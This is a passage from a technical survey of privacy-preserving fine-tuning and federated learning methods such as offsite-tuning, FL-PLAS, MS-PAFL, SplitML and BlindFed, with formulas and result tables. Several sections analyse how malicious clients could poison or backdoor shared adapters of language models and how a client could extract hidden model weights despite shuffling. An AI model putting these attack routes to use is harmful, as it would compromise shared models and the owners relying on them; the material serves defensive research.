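The emulators are almost useless at mathematics, as the model owner wants. The untuned model solved 177 problems (13.42%) when its prompt included worked examples. Offsite-tuning and FedOT made the model worse, while FedBiOT's best result was 201 problems. Wu and colleagues give no score for direct fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much improvement was possible.

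FedBiOT also did better when the clients' data differed. In a test where nine clients each held programs in a different language, FedBiOT's final model wrote correct Java code on the first attempt 12.93% of the time, compared with 9.57% for offsite-tuning and 6.30% for FedOT.

### ScaleOT and GradOT: choosing what to compress

Dropping layers at regular intervals assumes that they all matter equally. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, let the model owner learn which ones matter. The owner builds a small replacement network, called a harmonizer, for every layer. It then creates three versions of the model at a time, each with a different half of the layers replaced, and measures their errors on public text. If version $j$ has error $L_j$, its reward is

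$$r_j = e^{-L_j} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} e^{-L_t}$$

Errors of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 would give rewards of about +0.023, −0.001 and −0.022. A positive reward raises the importance of the layers that a version kept, and a negative reward lowers it. After many trials, the most important layers become the adapter, and harmonizers replace the least important quarter of the model.

The harmonizers alone made the model owner's problem worse. With GPT2-XL, they raised the returned adapter's score from 48.3% to 50.1%, but they raised the tuned emulator's from 45.4% to 48.5%, so the gap narrowed to 1.6 points. Yao and colleagues therefore added a step to weaken the emulator. In each remaining layer, it replaces the weight matrices of the attention component, which combines information from different words, with simpler, lower-rank approximations. The emulator's score fell to 45.0%, while the returned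 adapter's fell only to 49.3%. Doing the same to the other main component of each layer damaged both the emulator and the returned adapter.

In Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, much of the same team derived a rule for this kind of selective damage. They treat compression as a small change $\delta$ to a block of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the error for those weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the change shifts the gradient by about $H\delta$ and the error by about $g \cdot \delta$. The owner wants gradients that stay the same, so that the adapter trains properly, and an error that rises, so that the emulator is worth less. It therefore looks for changes with a low value of

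$$\lVert H\delta\rVert_1 - \lambda\,(g \cdot \delta)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the owner can remove one of two components. Removing either would shift the gradient by 0.2, but removing the first would raise the error by 0.5, while removing the second would raise it by only 0.1. Their scores are −0.3 and +0.1, so the owner removes the first.

These approximations hold only for small changes. GradOT removes about 40% of the parameters in OPT-1.3B's middle layers, but it still worked about as well as ScaleOT. The table uses the same eight question sets as before, on which the untuned model scored 42.5% and the directly fine-tuned model scored 49.9%. CRaSh also needs no distillation, and it replaces the layers it removes with repeats of the layers it keeps.

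| Method | Tuned emulator | Full model with returned adapter | Gap | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 | 60 hours |
| Offsite-tuning, not distilled | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 | Not given |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 | Not given |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 | 5 hours |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 10 minutes |

GradOT's clearest advantage is speed. The newer methods serve the model owner better than the original offsite-tuning does, but a data owner who keeps the emulator still loses less than five points. Every tuned emulator in the table also outperforms the untuned full model.

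The gaps were wider on LLaMA-7B, at 6.1 points for GradOT and 8.4 for ScaleOT. Both methods raised the full model from 49.8% to 58.2%, but neither paper compares this with direct fine-tuning. *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023) avoids having to distill an emulator, but its data owner has to send prompts to the model owner during training.

### FedProxy and the shortfall against centralised training

In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the results were unfavorable. They divided each dataset among four clients and compressed LLaMA2-7B by half. The table gives average accuracy on four question sets and on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

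| Method | Questions | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Offsite-tuning | 47.0% | 55.4% |
| FedOT | 47.7% | 58.3% |
| FedBiOT | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| FedProxy | 59.4% | 80.4% |
| Centralised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 88.6% |

On the questions, centralised fine-tuning gained 19.9 points and FedOT gained 1.7, about 8% as much. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect results on OPT-1.3B.

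The choice of tasks is one reason, since much of the shortfall came from CommonsenseQA, which the earlier papers did not use. Centralised training raised accuracy on it from 30.8% to 78.3%, while FedOT reached only 33.5%. An adapter may be enough when a model needs small adjustments but not when it has a lot to learn. The training also differed. Fan and colleagues used LoRA with one learning rate, while Xiao and colleagues trained whole layers and tried five rates. The shortfall was smaller on Mistral-7B, where FedOT scored 61.9% on the questions and centralised training scored 69.4%.

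FedProxy gets closer by letting clients train more of the model. The server measures how much each layer changes the values that pass through it and removes the layers that change them least. The remaining layers form a smaller model, the proxy, and clients attach LoRA matrices to all of its layers. After training, the server replaces the original layers in the full model with the trained ones. The initial download is the same size as FedOT's, about 3.5 billion parameters, but each round transfers four times as much data.

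This accuracy has a downside for the model owner. On GLUE, the tuned proxy scored 86.0% by itself, while the full model with the trained layers put back scored 80.4%, so clients end up with a better model for these tasks than the owner has. The full model kept its lead on the questions, by 59.4% to 42.6%. Fan and colleagues argue that the proxy protects the owner because it is weak before training, but clients keep the trained version. The researchers also state that by protection they mean less exposure of the original model, with no formal guarantee.

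### Nobody has tried to rebuild the model

None of these papers attempts model extraction. They support the claim that an emulator protects the owner with the gap between two test scores, which measures how useful the emulator is on its own but not how far a thief could get by using it as a starting point. Xiao and colleagues say they have not ruled out leaks, and they list reconstruction of the full model as a question for future research.

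If the owner drops layers without distillation, the remaining layers are exact copies. The OPT-6.7B customer receives 22 of the model's 32 layers this way, so a thief would have to replace the other ten. ScaleOT suggests that this might be easy. Its harmonizers repair a model with missing layers by training only 1% to 2% of the parameters, and they learn by predicting the next word in public text, which a thief could also do.

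Wu and colleagues criticise offsite-tuning for exposing so many layers. They argue that FedBiOT reveals only the adapter's original parameters, since the server has altered the emulator. But in their formulas, the server alters the emulator through LoRA matrices, which leave the underlying weights unchanged and which it sends separately. If the system works this way in practice, a client could discard the LoRA matrices and recover the original layers. With a fifth of the middle layers dropped, the client would have 26 of the model's 32 layers.

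An owner who sells emulators of different sizes also risks customers combining them. If one customer of the 24-layer model gets eight undistilled middle layers and another gets ten, with both sets chosen by the same even spacing, together they hold 12 of the 20 middle layers, plus all four adapter layers.

A thief who can also query the finished model has an even greater advantage, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues found with partly protected models. An owner who wants a mathematical guarantee would have to encrypt the layers instead of compressing them.

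### Poisoned adapters are also untested

The papers do not test poisoning or backdoors either, although the model owner installs layers trained by an outside party in its full model. In the OPT-1.3B example, the returned adapter holds about a sixth of the model's parameters. A malicious data owner can test a backdoor only on the emulator, but the backdoor would probably carry over to the full model, because the method depends on training carrying over in the same way.

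With a single customer, the damage may be limited because that customer is likely to be the adapted model's main user. The risk is greater when many clients share the result. FedBiOT uses plain weighted averaging, so a single client could take over the adapter by model replacement. The penalty for moving too far would not prevent this, because each client applies the penalty itself. The server's training would not remove the poison, since it changes only the emulator.

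FedProxy's averaging rule is more elaborate but was designed for honest clients with different tasks. It gives client $k$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{j \neq k} |S_{k,j}|\Big)$$

where $S_{k,j}$ is the similarity between the updates of clients $k$ and $j$, from −1 to 1. This rewards attackers who copy each other. If two of eight clients send the same poisoned update and the other six send updates unrelated to anyone else's, each attacker gets 2.72 times the weight of an honest client, and the pair gets about 48% of the total. Because the formula ignores the sign of the similarity, it also gives extra weight to a client that pushes in exactly the opposite direction to everyone else.

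### What the data owner still reveals

The data owner keeps its records but returns an adapter trained on them. The model owner has the adapter's original weights and the emulator, so it could attempt gradient inversion. None of the papers tests this attack or covers a malicious model owner who designs the emulator to make it easier. FedProxy would also be difficult to combine with secure aggregation, because its server compares individual updates.

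Using the finished model can again require the data owner to share private data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a hospital could adapt a model to its patient records and then use it to write medical reports. But the adapted model stays with its owner, so the hospital would have to send patient details with every request. They leave this problem to other methods. Wu and colleagues suggest using the tuned emulator for confidential work, such as drafting a petition, and the full model for everything else. This keeps the confidential work private but limits it to a model that the model owner has made as weak as it can.

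Yao and colleagues note that developers have added offsite-tuning to federated learning frameworks, but none of these papers describes an organisation using it on real private data. The papers' experiments also used models whose weights anyone can download, so none of them put a secret model at risk.

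## FL-PLAS and MS-PAFL: each client keeps some layers to itself

Offsite-tuning protects a company's model from its customers. When hospitals train a model for their own use, there is no company's model to protect, so each hospital can hold a complete network, send some of its layers to a server for averaging and keep the rest local.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this on medical images in *FLOP*. Each client shares its feature extractor, the early layers that turn an image into general features such as shapes and textures. It withholds its classifier, the last few layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues argue that the classifier carries the most information about a hospital's patients because it is closest to the labels.

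Keeping the classifier private did not reduce accuracy. In one test, five clients held different mixes of digestive tract images. A standard network with a private classifier correctly classified 95.05% of the clients' own test images, compared with 88.85% in ordinary federated learning. A private classifier can adapt to the cases its hospital sees most often. When all the clients had similar data, the advantage almost disappeared (98.00% against 97.82%).

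*Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel, 2021) measured privacy, which Yang and colleagues did not. Clients trained a model to recognise activities such as walking and jogging from a phone's motion sensors, and shared only two early layers. A curious server tried to infer each user's gender from the updates. In ordinary federated learning, it guessed gender correctly about 90% of the time on one dataset. Withholding the later layers made the server's guesses about gender and excess weight 10% to 20% less accurate, a bigger reduction than adding noise to the whole update achieved. But even a 20% reduction would leave the server right about gender at least 70% of the time.

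### FL-PLAS: trapping the backdoor in the attacker's classifier

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, use the same division to stop backdoors. Each round has three steps.

1. The server sends every participating client the current feature extractor.
2. Each client joins it to its own classifier and trains the whole network on its own data.
3. The clients upload only their extractors, and the server takes the usual weighted average.

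A backdoor links a trigger to a label, and the classifier chooses the label. If the attacker's classifier learns that a white square means "0", that link stays on the attacker's machine. The honest clients' classifiers train only on clean data, so they never learn it.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a clean model and a backdoored one to classify handwritten digits, then swapped their classifiers. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the backdoored classifier and 10% of the time with the clean one, regardless of which extractor was used. The attack success rate would also be about 10% on a clean model, because roughly a tenth of the test digits already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

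The experiment shows where a backdoor ends up when the attacker trains normally, but it does not rule out an attacker deliberately putting one in the extractor.

### Results with 90% malicious clients

Most defences against poisoning assume an honest majority. Zhang and colleagues tested FL-PLAS with 100 clients, up to 90 of them malicious. Thirty of the 100 took part in each round. The attackers poisoned 30% of their data in one of three ways. In the trigger attack, they added a small white mark to pictures and changed the labels. They labelled green cars as birds in the semantic attack, and a rare kind of aircraft picture as trucks in the edge-case attack. The semantic and edge-case tests used CIFAR-10.

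The table gives results with 90% malicious clients, in per cent.

| Attack | Attack success: averaging, FLTrust, FL-PLAS | Accuracy: averaging, FLTrust, FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, MNIST | 100, 10, 10 | 97, 95, 94 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35, 11, 5 | 65, 79, 76 |
| Trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49, 1, 1 | 34, 45, 47 |
| Semantic | 46, 1, 0.4 | 76, 73, 77 |
| Edge-case | 84, 85, 47 | 69, 71, 75 |

FL-PLAS did about as well as FLTrust against the trigger and semantic attacks, without the clean data that FLTrust's server needs. It lost some accuracy on MNIST because the network there has only four layers, and clients kept two of them private.

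The figures for FL-PLAS are averages over the honest clients' own models, because the clients share no complete model. Those clients' classifiers are never trained on false labels, so a malicious majority is less of a problem for FL-PLAS than for a defence that must identify the honest updates.

The edge-case attack still worked 47% of the time. A likely reason is that honest clients have few or no pictures of this kind, so their classifiers never learn to label them correctly.

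Attack success also depends on where the network is split. On CIFAR-10, again with 90% malicious clients, it was 10.9% when clients shared 11 layers and 36.9% when they shared 12. The extra layer raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. So the backdoor was not confined to the last layer, and a designer would have to find where to split each type of network safely.

### Backdoors that travel through the shared layers

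An attacker that controls its own training can attack the shared feature extractor directly. Suppose the target label is "cat". The attacker trains the extractor to produce cat-like features for any picture with the trigger, even one of a lorry. An honest client's classifier has learned to map cat-like features to the label "cat", so it will classify the lorry as a cat.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, showed that an attack can succeed against private classifiers by poisoning the extractor while keeping the attacker's classifier similar to an honest one. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) had found that private layers give good protection against attackers who can only change their own data. Ye and colleagues confirmed this for private classifiers. With two malicious clients out of 50, ordinary data poisoning succeeded only 14% of the time on MNIST. Their own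 attack succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. When the honest clients discarded their classifiers and trained new ones on clean data, it still succeeded 89% of the time on MNIST.

The attack was weaker when the clients' data differed a lot, because their classifiers then differed too. Sharing fewer layers also weakened the attack, but the model performed worse. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) similarly reports that older backdoor attacks fail against personalised models, while attacks designed for the shared part of the model succeed.

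Nobody has published a test of these attacks on FL-PLAS. Zhang and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who tamper with training, but the attackers in their experiments only poisoned data. FL-PLAS is probably vulnerable, because its clients divide their models in essentially the same way as the clients Ye and colleagues attacked.

Poisoned data alone can sometimes plant a backdoor in honest clients' models, even when each client keeps its classifier private. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four airlines training a model to predict engine failures. One airline added an unusually low temperature reading to some of its records as a trigger and labelled those engines healthy. Under plain averaging, the trigger hid 95% of faults from the model, while the model's ordinary accuracy barely changed.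 With private classifiers, the trigger still hid an average of 63% of faults from the honest airlines' models, although the figure varied widely between runs.

Mitra and colleagues then applied the Krum defence to the shared layers, which reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% with a small loss of accuracy. But when Zhang and colleagues tested Krum with 90% malicious clients, the MNIST backdoor succeeded every time. Adding Krum to FL-PLAS would therefore remove its main advantage, which is that it resists backdoors even when most clients are malicious.

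FL-PLAS also does little against an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. The server averages the extractors without checking them, so one client could take over the shared layers by model replacement. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work.

### MS-PAFL: noise only where the server can see

The shared layers can also reveal information about a client's data. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with differential privacy. In its scheme, MS-PAFL, clients add noise only to the public part of the model.

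Each client trains both parts on its own data. It then clips the public part to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{w}_{i,\text{pub}} = \frac{w_{i,\text{pub}}}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert w_{i,\text{pub}}\rVert / C\right)} + \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The server averages the noisy public parts from the set $\mathcal{X}_t$ of clients who took part in the round:

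$$w_{\text{pub},\,t+1} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_t|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{X}_t} \tilde{w}_{i,\text{pub}}$$

Each client downloads this average and joins it to its own private part, which never receives any noise.

The amount of noise per parameter depends on the desired guarantee $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for one upload:

$$\sigma = \frac{2C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this gives $\sigma \approx 8.7\,C$. The noise on a single parameter would typically be several times as large as the entire clipped public part, so designers have good reason to look for ways to reduce it.

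The total noise depends on the number of shared parameters, $d$, even though $d$ does not appear in the formula. The noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Suppose a model has a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$. If the client shares all of them, the length is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If it shares a quarter, or 250,000, the length is 0.01 × 500 = 5. Sharing a quarter of the parameters therefore halves the total noise, although each shared parameter is as noisy as before.

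### How random participation strengthens the guarantee

In each round, every client secretly decides at random whether to take part, so someone who studies the new average cannot be sure that a particular client's records affected it. This uncertainty strengthens the privacy guarantee without extra noise. Clients also train on a random sample of their records, which adds to the uncertainty.

Let $p$ be the chance that a client takes part, $q$ the share of its records that it uses in a round and $\varepsilon_\ell$ the guarantee for a single upload, which can be at most 1 here. Leaving out a correction that is negligible with 100 clients, Li and colleagues' result for one round is

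$$\varepsilon_{\text{round}} \le \ln\left[1 + p\left(e^{2q\varepsilon_\ell} - 1\right)\right]$$

For small values this is about $2pq\,\varepsilon_\ell$, so halving the chance of taking part roughly halves the privacy loss. The loss builds up over rounds, and Li and colleagues bound the total with a standard composition formula. The table applies both formulas with $\varepsilon_\ell = 1$, $q = 0.2$, and a failure probability of 0.0001, which the composition formula adds. A lower $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

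| Chance of taking part | $\varepsilon$ after one round | $\varepsilon$ after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 36.8 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2.3 |

This slows learning because fewer clients contribute to each round. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose as clients became more likely to take part.

The benefit depends on the server not knowing which clients took part. Li and colleagues assume that the server sees only the combined update and the number of clients, and they suggest using secure aggregation to achieve this. Secure aggregation hides the contents of each client's update but not necessarily which clients sent one, so the clients might also need a way to take part anonymously.

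### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits what a curious server or client can learn about any single record from the public parts that clients release. It does not cover the private part, which could reveal training data if a hospital later published its complete model or let outsiders query it. Li and colleagues do not claim that the private part is safe from every inference attack. The scheme also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it does not address poisoning.

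The proof appears to have a gap too. It assumes that a record has no influence in a round if the client's random sample leaves it out. But the private part carries over from earlier rounds without noise, and it may have been trained on that record before, so the record can still influence how the client trains the public part. This would weaken the benefit from sampling records, but not the benefit from random participation, since an absent client sends nothing.

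The experiments used MNIST and Adult, a set of census records, with 100 clients in most tests. For Adult, the total $\varepsilon$ was 2, so one record can make any outcome at most about 7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. For MNIST, it was 20, which raises that factor to about 485 million and provides almost no guarantee.

The experiments also give little support for withholding much of the model. Accuracy improved steadily as the public share rose from 10% to 90%, so the benefit of learning from other clients outweighed the extra noise. Most of the other tests used the 90% setting, where splitting makes the noise vector only about 5% shorter. Li and colleagues compare MS-PAFL with a method that has neither splitting nor the benefit of random sampling, so much of MS-PAFL's advantage may come from the sampling.

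### SplitML: encrypting what the clients share

*SplitML* (Trivedi, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) hides each client's contribution with homomorphic encryption. Trivedi and colleagues designed it for organisations that want to detect attacks on their computer networks together without exchanging logs. Clients share the layers nearest the input, which they call the "top" layers, and keep the later "bottom" layers private. The private layers can differ in number and size, so each organisation can choose a model that suits its own systems.

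Before training, the clients create a joint public key, and each keeps its own secret key. In each round, they encrypt their shared layers with the public key. The server averages the encrypted weights without being able to read them. Each client then partly decrypts the average, and the server combines these partial decryptions to read it. In the standard version, decryption requires every client's secret key.

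The server and all the clients therefore see the averaged layers in every round. The encryption hides only the individual contributions, much as secure aggregation does. If all clients but one collude, they can subtract their own weights from the average and recover the remaining client's. The encryption software adds some noise during decryption, but Trivedi and colleagues do not calculate a differential-privacy guarantee for it.

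Encryption and averaging took about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds of a 25-to-30-second training pass. The shared layers had only 64 parameters in total and all the clients ran on one laptop, so these timings are little evidence of how long the same steps would take for a network with millions of parameters.

After training, a client whose model gives an uncertain result for a log entry can send encrypted activations from the last shared layer to the other clients. They run these through their own private layers without decrypting them and return encrypted votes. In one test on 2,528 uncertain entries, combining the scores gave 88.77% accuracy, compared with 87.70% for the best single model. In another test, both ways of combining the votes did much worse than the best single model.

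Trivedi and colleagues also argue that private layers can compensate for poisoned shared ones. In a test with five clients, three sent the value 999 for every shared weight, and the two honest clients' accuracy did not fall. But 96% of one honest client's logs were anomalies, and the other's were all normal. A model that always gave each client's most common label would have scored just as well.

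In a test with three clients, two of them malicious, the honest client's accuracy fell from 95.90% to 89.80% when its output layer was its only private layer. It fell to 53.38%, close to guessing, when the client had two more private layers and all the clients used the same design. The lower accuracy with more private layers is evidence against the idea that they absorb the damage.

### Which end to withhold

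| Scheme | What each client keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | The last layers | They depend most on the client's own labels |
| FL-PLAS | The last layers | Backdoors from poisoned data tend to form there |
| SplitML | The last layers, in any design | Each client can adapt them to its own systems |
| MS-PAFL | A fixed share of the parameters | The total noise is smaller |

In MS-PAFL's test on a convolutional network, each client withheld the same proportion of every layer, so the method does not depend on withholding a particular end of the network.

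The other three share the early layers because general features are useful to everyone and improve with more data. Unlike in SplitFed, each client runs the whole network itself, so it sends no activations during training.

The evidence that the last layers reveal the most is weak. Jourdan and colleagues found that withholding them helped, but did not try withholding the first layers instead. Trivedi and colleagues used each half of a digit-recognition network to try to identify training records, and the early layers leaked slightly more on average. But their attacks were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

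None of these schemes hides the shared layers from the other clients. Encryption could hide them only if the clients never decrypted the average, and in SplitML they decrypt it every round. The shared layers can be almost the whole model. Zhang and colleagues list five common image networks in which the classifier makes up between 0.05% and 0.38% of the parameters. If only the classifier were private, a company that joined the federation just to copy the model would get more than 99% of its parameters and would only have to train a small classifier.

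## BlindFed: adapting a hidden foundation model with encrypted data

FL-PLAS and SplitML do not suit a company that wants to keep its model secret. BlindFed lets such a company keep a foundation model (a large pretrained model that others can adapt to narrower tasks) on its own server. *A Framework for Double-Blind Federated Adaptation of Foundation Models* (Tastan and Nandakumar, 2025) calls this arrangement "double-blind", meaning that the data owners should learn nothing about the foundation model or each other's data, and the model owner should learn nothing about the data.

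The data owners encrypt their images, the server runs its model on them, and the data owners train small adapters on the results. Tastan and Nandakumar assume the server has plenty of computing power, while the data owners may not even be able to store the model. They also assume that all parties follow the protocol but may try to learn each other's private information.

The BlindFed experiments used ViT-Base, an image model with about 86 million parameters. It turns a picture into 577 tokens of 768 numbers each and passes them through 12 transformer blocks.

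### Polynomials in place of softmax and division

BlindFed uses CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption for real numbers. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, explain that CKKS can only add encrypted numbers, multiply them and rotate their positions. A transformer needs other operations too. Its attention component, for example, uses softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1:

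$$\text{softmax}(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This requires exponentials and a division. Tastan and Nandakumar replace the exponential with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication:

$$e^x \approx \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{x^k}{k!}$$

The polynomial is very accurate near zero but poor further away. At $x = 1$ it gives 2.7181 (the true value is 2.7183), but at $x = -4$ it gives 2.16 (the true value is 0.018). If two tokens have scores of 1 and −4, softmax should give them weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. With the polynomial, the weights are 55.8% and 44.2%, so a token the model should ignore gets almost as much attention as the other one.

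For division, they use a product that works when $x$ is between 0 and 2:

$$\frac{1}{x} \approx \prod_{i=0}^{7}\left(1 + (1-x)^{2^i}\right)$$

At $x = 0.5$, the first three factors give 1.992, close to the correct answer of 2. But at $x = 0.001$, all eight factors give only 226 instead of 1,000. The server divides its values by the largest value it expects so that they fall in the valid range, which makes the result least accurate for unusually small values.

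More terms would reduce these errors, but a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, someone has to refresh it, either by decrypting and re-encrypting it or by bootstrapping, a slow procedure that works without the key.

Tastan and Nandakumar tested different polynomials on skin images, training each version for one pass over the data. A degree-2 approximation of the exponential gave 75.2% accuracy, degree 6 gave 84.4%, and the exact function gave 86.9%. In a separate test of division, accuracy was 57.9% with the setting at 2, 83.0% at 7 (the version above), and 83.2% with exact division.

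Another option is to remove softmax. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier design that weights tokens by the distance between their vectors. This design needs no division. It takes exponentials only of zero or negative numbers, so the results stay between 0 and 1 and are easier to approximate.

### Retraining the altered model

The original weights suit the exact functions, so the server retrains the model before any client joins. It first fine-tunes the original model, the "teacher", on an auxiliary dataset of its own. It then uses distillation to train the altered model, the "student". For 15 passes over the data, the student tries to match the teacher's attention scores and block outputs by minimising

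$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big\lVert A_i^S - A_i^T\big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert H^S - H^T\big\rVert^2$$

Here $A_i^S$ and $A_i^T$ are the student's and teacher's scores in the $i$-th of $h$ parallel parts of the attention component, and $H^S$ and $H^T$ are their outputs. For another 15 passes, the student learns to match the teacher's final predictions.

Unlike the emulator in offsite-tuning, the student has as many blocks as the teacher and never leaves the server. The auxiliary data doesn't have to resemble the clients' data. When the clients held skin images, BlindFed reached 68.3% accuracy with auxiliary skin images from another centre and 65.8% with Tiny-ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs.

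### One pass through the hidden blocks

1. The client encrypts a batch of images with its own key and sends it to the server.
2. The server runs the first block on the encrypted batch, shuffles the order of the images and returns the encrypted outputs.
3. The client decrypts the outputs and keeps them for training. It also encrypts them again and sends them back, which gives the server fresh ciphertexts without bootstrapping.
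4. The server and client repeat this for the other 11 blocks.
5. The client trains its adapters and a classifier on the outputs.
6. The clients combine their adapters and classifiers by secure aggregation, and each receives the average.

Write $b_\ell$ for the output of block $\ell$. The adapters start from the last block's output, $H_0 = b_{12}$, and then bring in the outputs of all the blocks in order:

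$$H_\ell = g_\ell(b_\ell + H_{\ell-1}) + H_{\ell-1}$$

Each $g_\ell$ is a small low-rank network, and the classifier predicts from $H_{12}$. Because the adapters sit beside the blocks, the training error passes back only through the adapters. With LoRA, it would also have to pass back through the hidden blocks, and the server would have to do that calculation under encryption too.

The adapters and classifier together have about 250,000 parameters, 0.3% as many as the foundation model. They are useless without the block outputs, so a data owner still needs the server to classify every new image.

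### How a client could copy a block

The server never sends its weights, but the client sees a block's inputs and outputs. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a client who knows enough of a linear layer's inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ can recover its secret weights $W$ by solving $Y = XW$. For example, suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. If the inputs (1, 0) give 3 and (0, 1) give −2, the weights must be 3 and −2.

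Solving for a layer with 768 inputs takes at least 768 independent examples, and two images provide 1,154 tokens. A whole transformer block is harder to solve because it has several layers with non-linear steps between them. But a client could train a copy to reproduce the block's outputs, much as the server trained its student. *VeilTune* (2026) reports that, in a different protocol, a data owner copied an adapter with 99.2% agreement using the hidden representations of only 32 samples.

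BlindFed's shuffling is supposed to prevent this. If the client doesn't know which output belongs to which input, it has no examples to learn from. The server can choose a new random order for every block in every round.

The trouble is that the adapters need the outputs of successive blocks for the same image. The server therefore tells the client how to rearrange one block's outputs to match the order of the next. Let the columns of $B_\ell$ be the images' outputs at block $\ell$, and let $\Pi_\ell$ be the shuffle. The client receives $B_{\ell-1}\Pi_{\ell-1}$, $B_\ell\Pi_\ell$ and the rearrangement $\Pi_{\ell-1}^{-1}\Pi_\ell$, and can calculate

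$$(B_{\ell-1}\Pi_{\ell-1})(\Pi_{\ell-1}^{-1}\Pi_\ell) = B_{\ell-1}\Pi_\ell$$

Suppose the outputs of block 2 arrive in the order C, A, B and those of block 3 in the order B, C, A. The server has to tell the client to move block 2's first output to second place, the second to third and the third to first, so that both sets are in the same order. The client still can't tell which image is A, but it now knows which input to block 3 produced which output, and that is enough to train a copy of that block.

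Tastan and Nandakumar prove only that a client cannot work out the original order of the images from the rearrangements alone, because every one of the $n!$ possible orders (about 20 trillion for a batch of 16) fits equally well. The proof is correct, but an attacker who wants to copy blocks 2 to 12 does not need the original order.

A client could also fill a batch with copies of one image, in which case shuffling would hide nothing. Li and colleagues note that earlier work does not count shuffling whole vectors as a defence, because an attacker can send a single token.

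Even shuffling the numbers inside each vector, which BlindFed does not do, has failed as a defense. Li and colleagues extracted close approximations of GPT-2's weights despite this shuffling, at an estimated query cost of less than a dollar. In *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a client recovered exact but unordered lists of layer values from ViT-B/16, which has the same general design as BlindFed's model.

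### Showing the client only some of the blocks

Tastan and Nandakumar worried about a different weakness in the shuffle. An image's outputs from neighbouring blocks tend to be similar, so a client might match them without any help. Based on the distances they report for a batch of eight images, choosing the closest match would pair all eight correctly between blocks 1 and 2, and four between blocks 11 and 12. Between blocks 1 and 3, it would pair only one correctly, about what chance would give.

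BlindFed therefore also hides some of the blocks, and never reveals two neighbours in the same pass. If the client sees the output of one block, it does not see the next. After a hidden block, the next one has a 50% chance of being visible. The probability $p_\ell$ that the client sees block $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = 0.5\,(1 - p_{\ell-1})$$

This fraction settles at one third, so the client sees about four of the 12 blocks in each pass. The adapters receive zeros in place of the others.

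The client still has to refresh the ciphertexts of the hidden blocks. The server adds random noise before sending them and subtracts it when they come back. This hides the real values only if the noise is large enough.

Hiding blocks makes copying harder, but a client that sees the outputs of blocks 3 and 5 still has examples of what blocks 4 and 5 do together. A copy of the pair would be as useful to a thief as separate copies of each. The blocks also stay fixed during training, so an image produces almost the same outputs in every pass, but the selection of visible blocks changes. With a batch of identical images, a client could therefore record the output of block 3 in one pass and that of block 4 in another.

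Tastan and Nandakumar did not try to extract the model, with or without hidden blocks. Their only evidence for this protection is the distances between outputs, which test whether a client can match images by similarity. They acknowledge that owners of valuable models would need more rigorous guarantees.

### Accuracy with five clients

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fed-ISIC2019 (skin images from several medical centres). Training lasted 50 rounds. The table shows percentage accuracy with five clients. BlindFed's figures include the hidden blocks. "Mixed" means the clients' data differed moderately, and "skewed" means it differed extremely.

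| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | BlindFed | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 97.25 | 97.18 | 94.27 | 91.91 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 88.57 | 89.79 | 84.89 | 74.47 |
| CIFAR-100, mixed | 86.11 | 85.68 | 77.89 | 74.14 |
| CIFAR-100, skewed | 78.82 | 76.47 | 65.84 | 53.17 |
| SVHN, mixed | 96.92 | 97.09 | 92.56 | 57.32 |
| SVHN, skewed | 76.01 | 75.45 | 74.34 | 33.85 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 69.85 | 68.80 | 65.81 | 57.89 |

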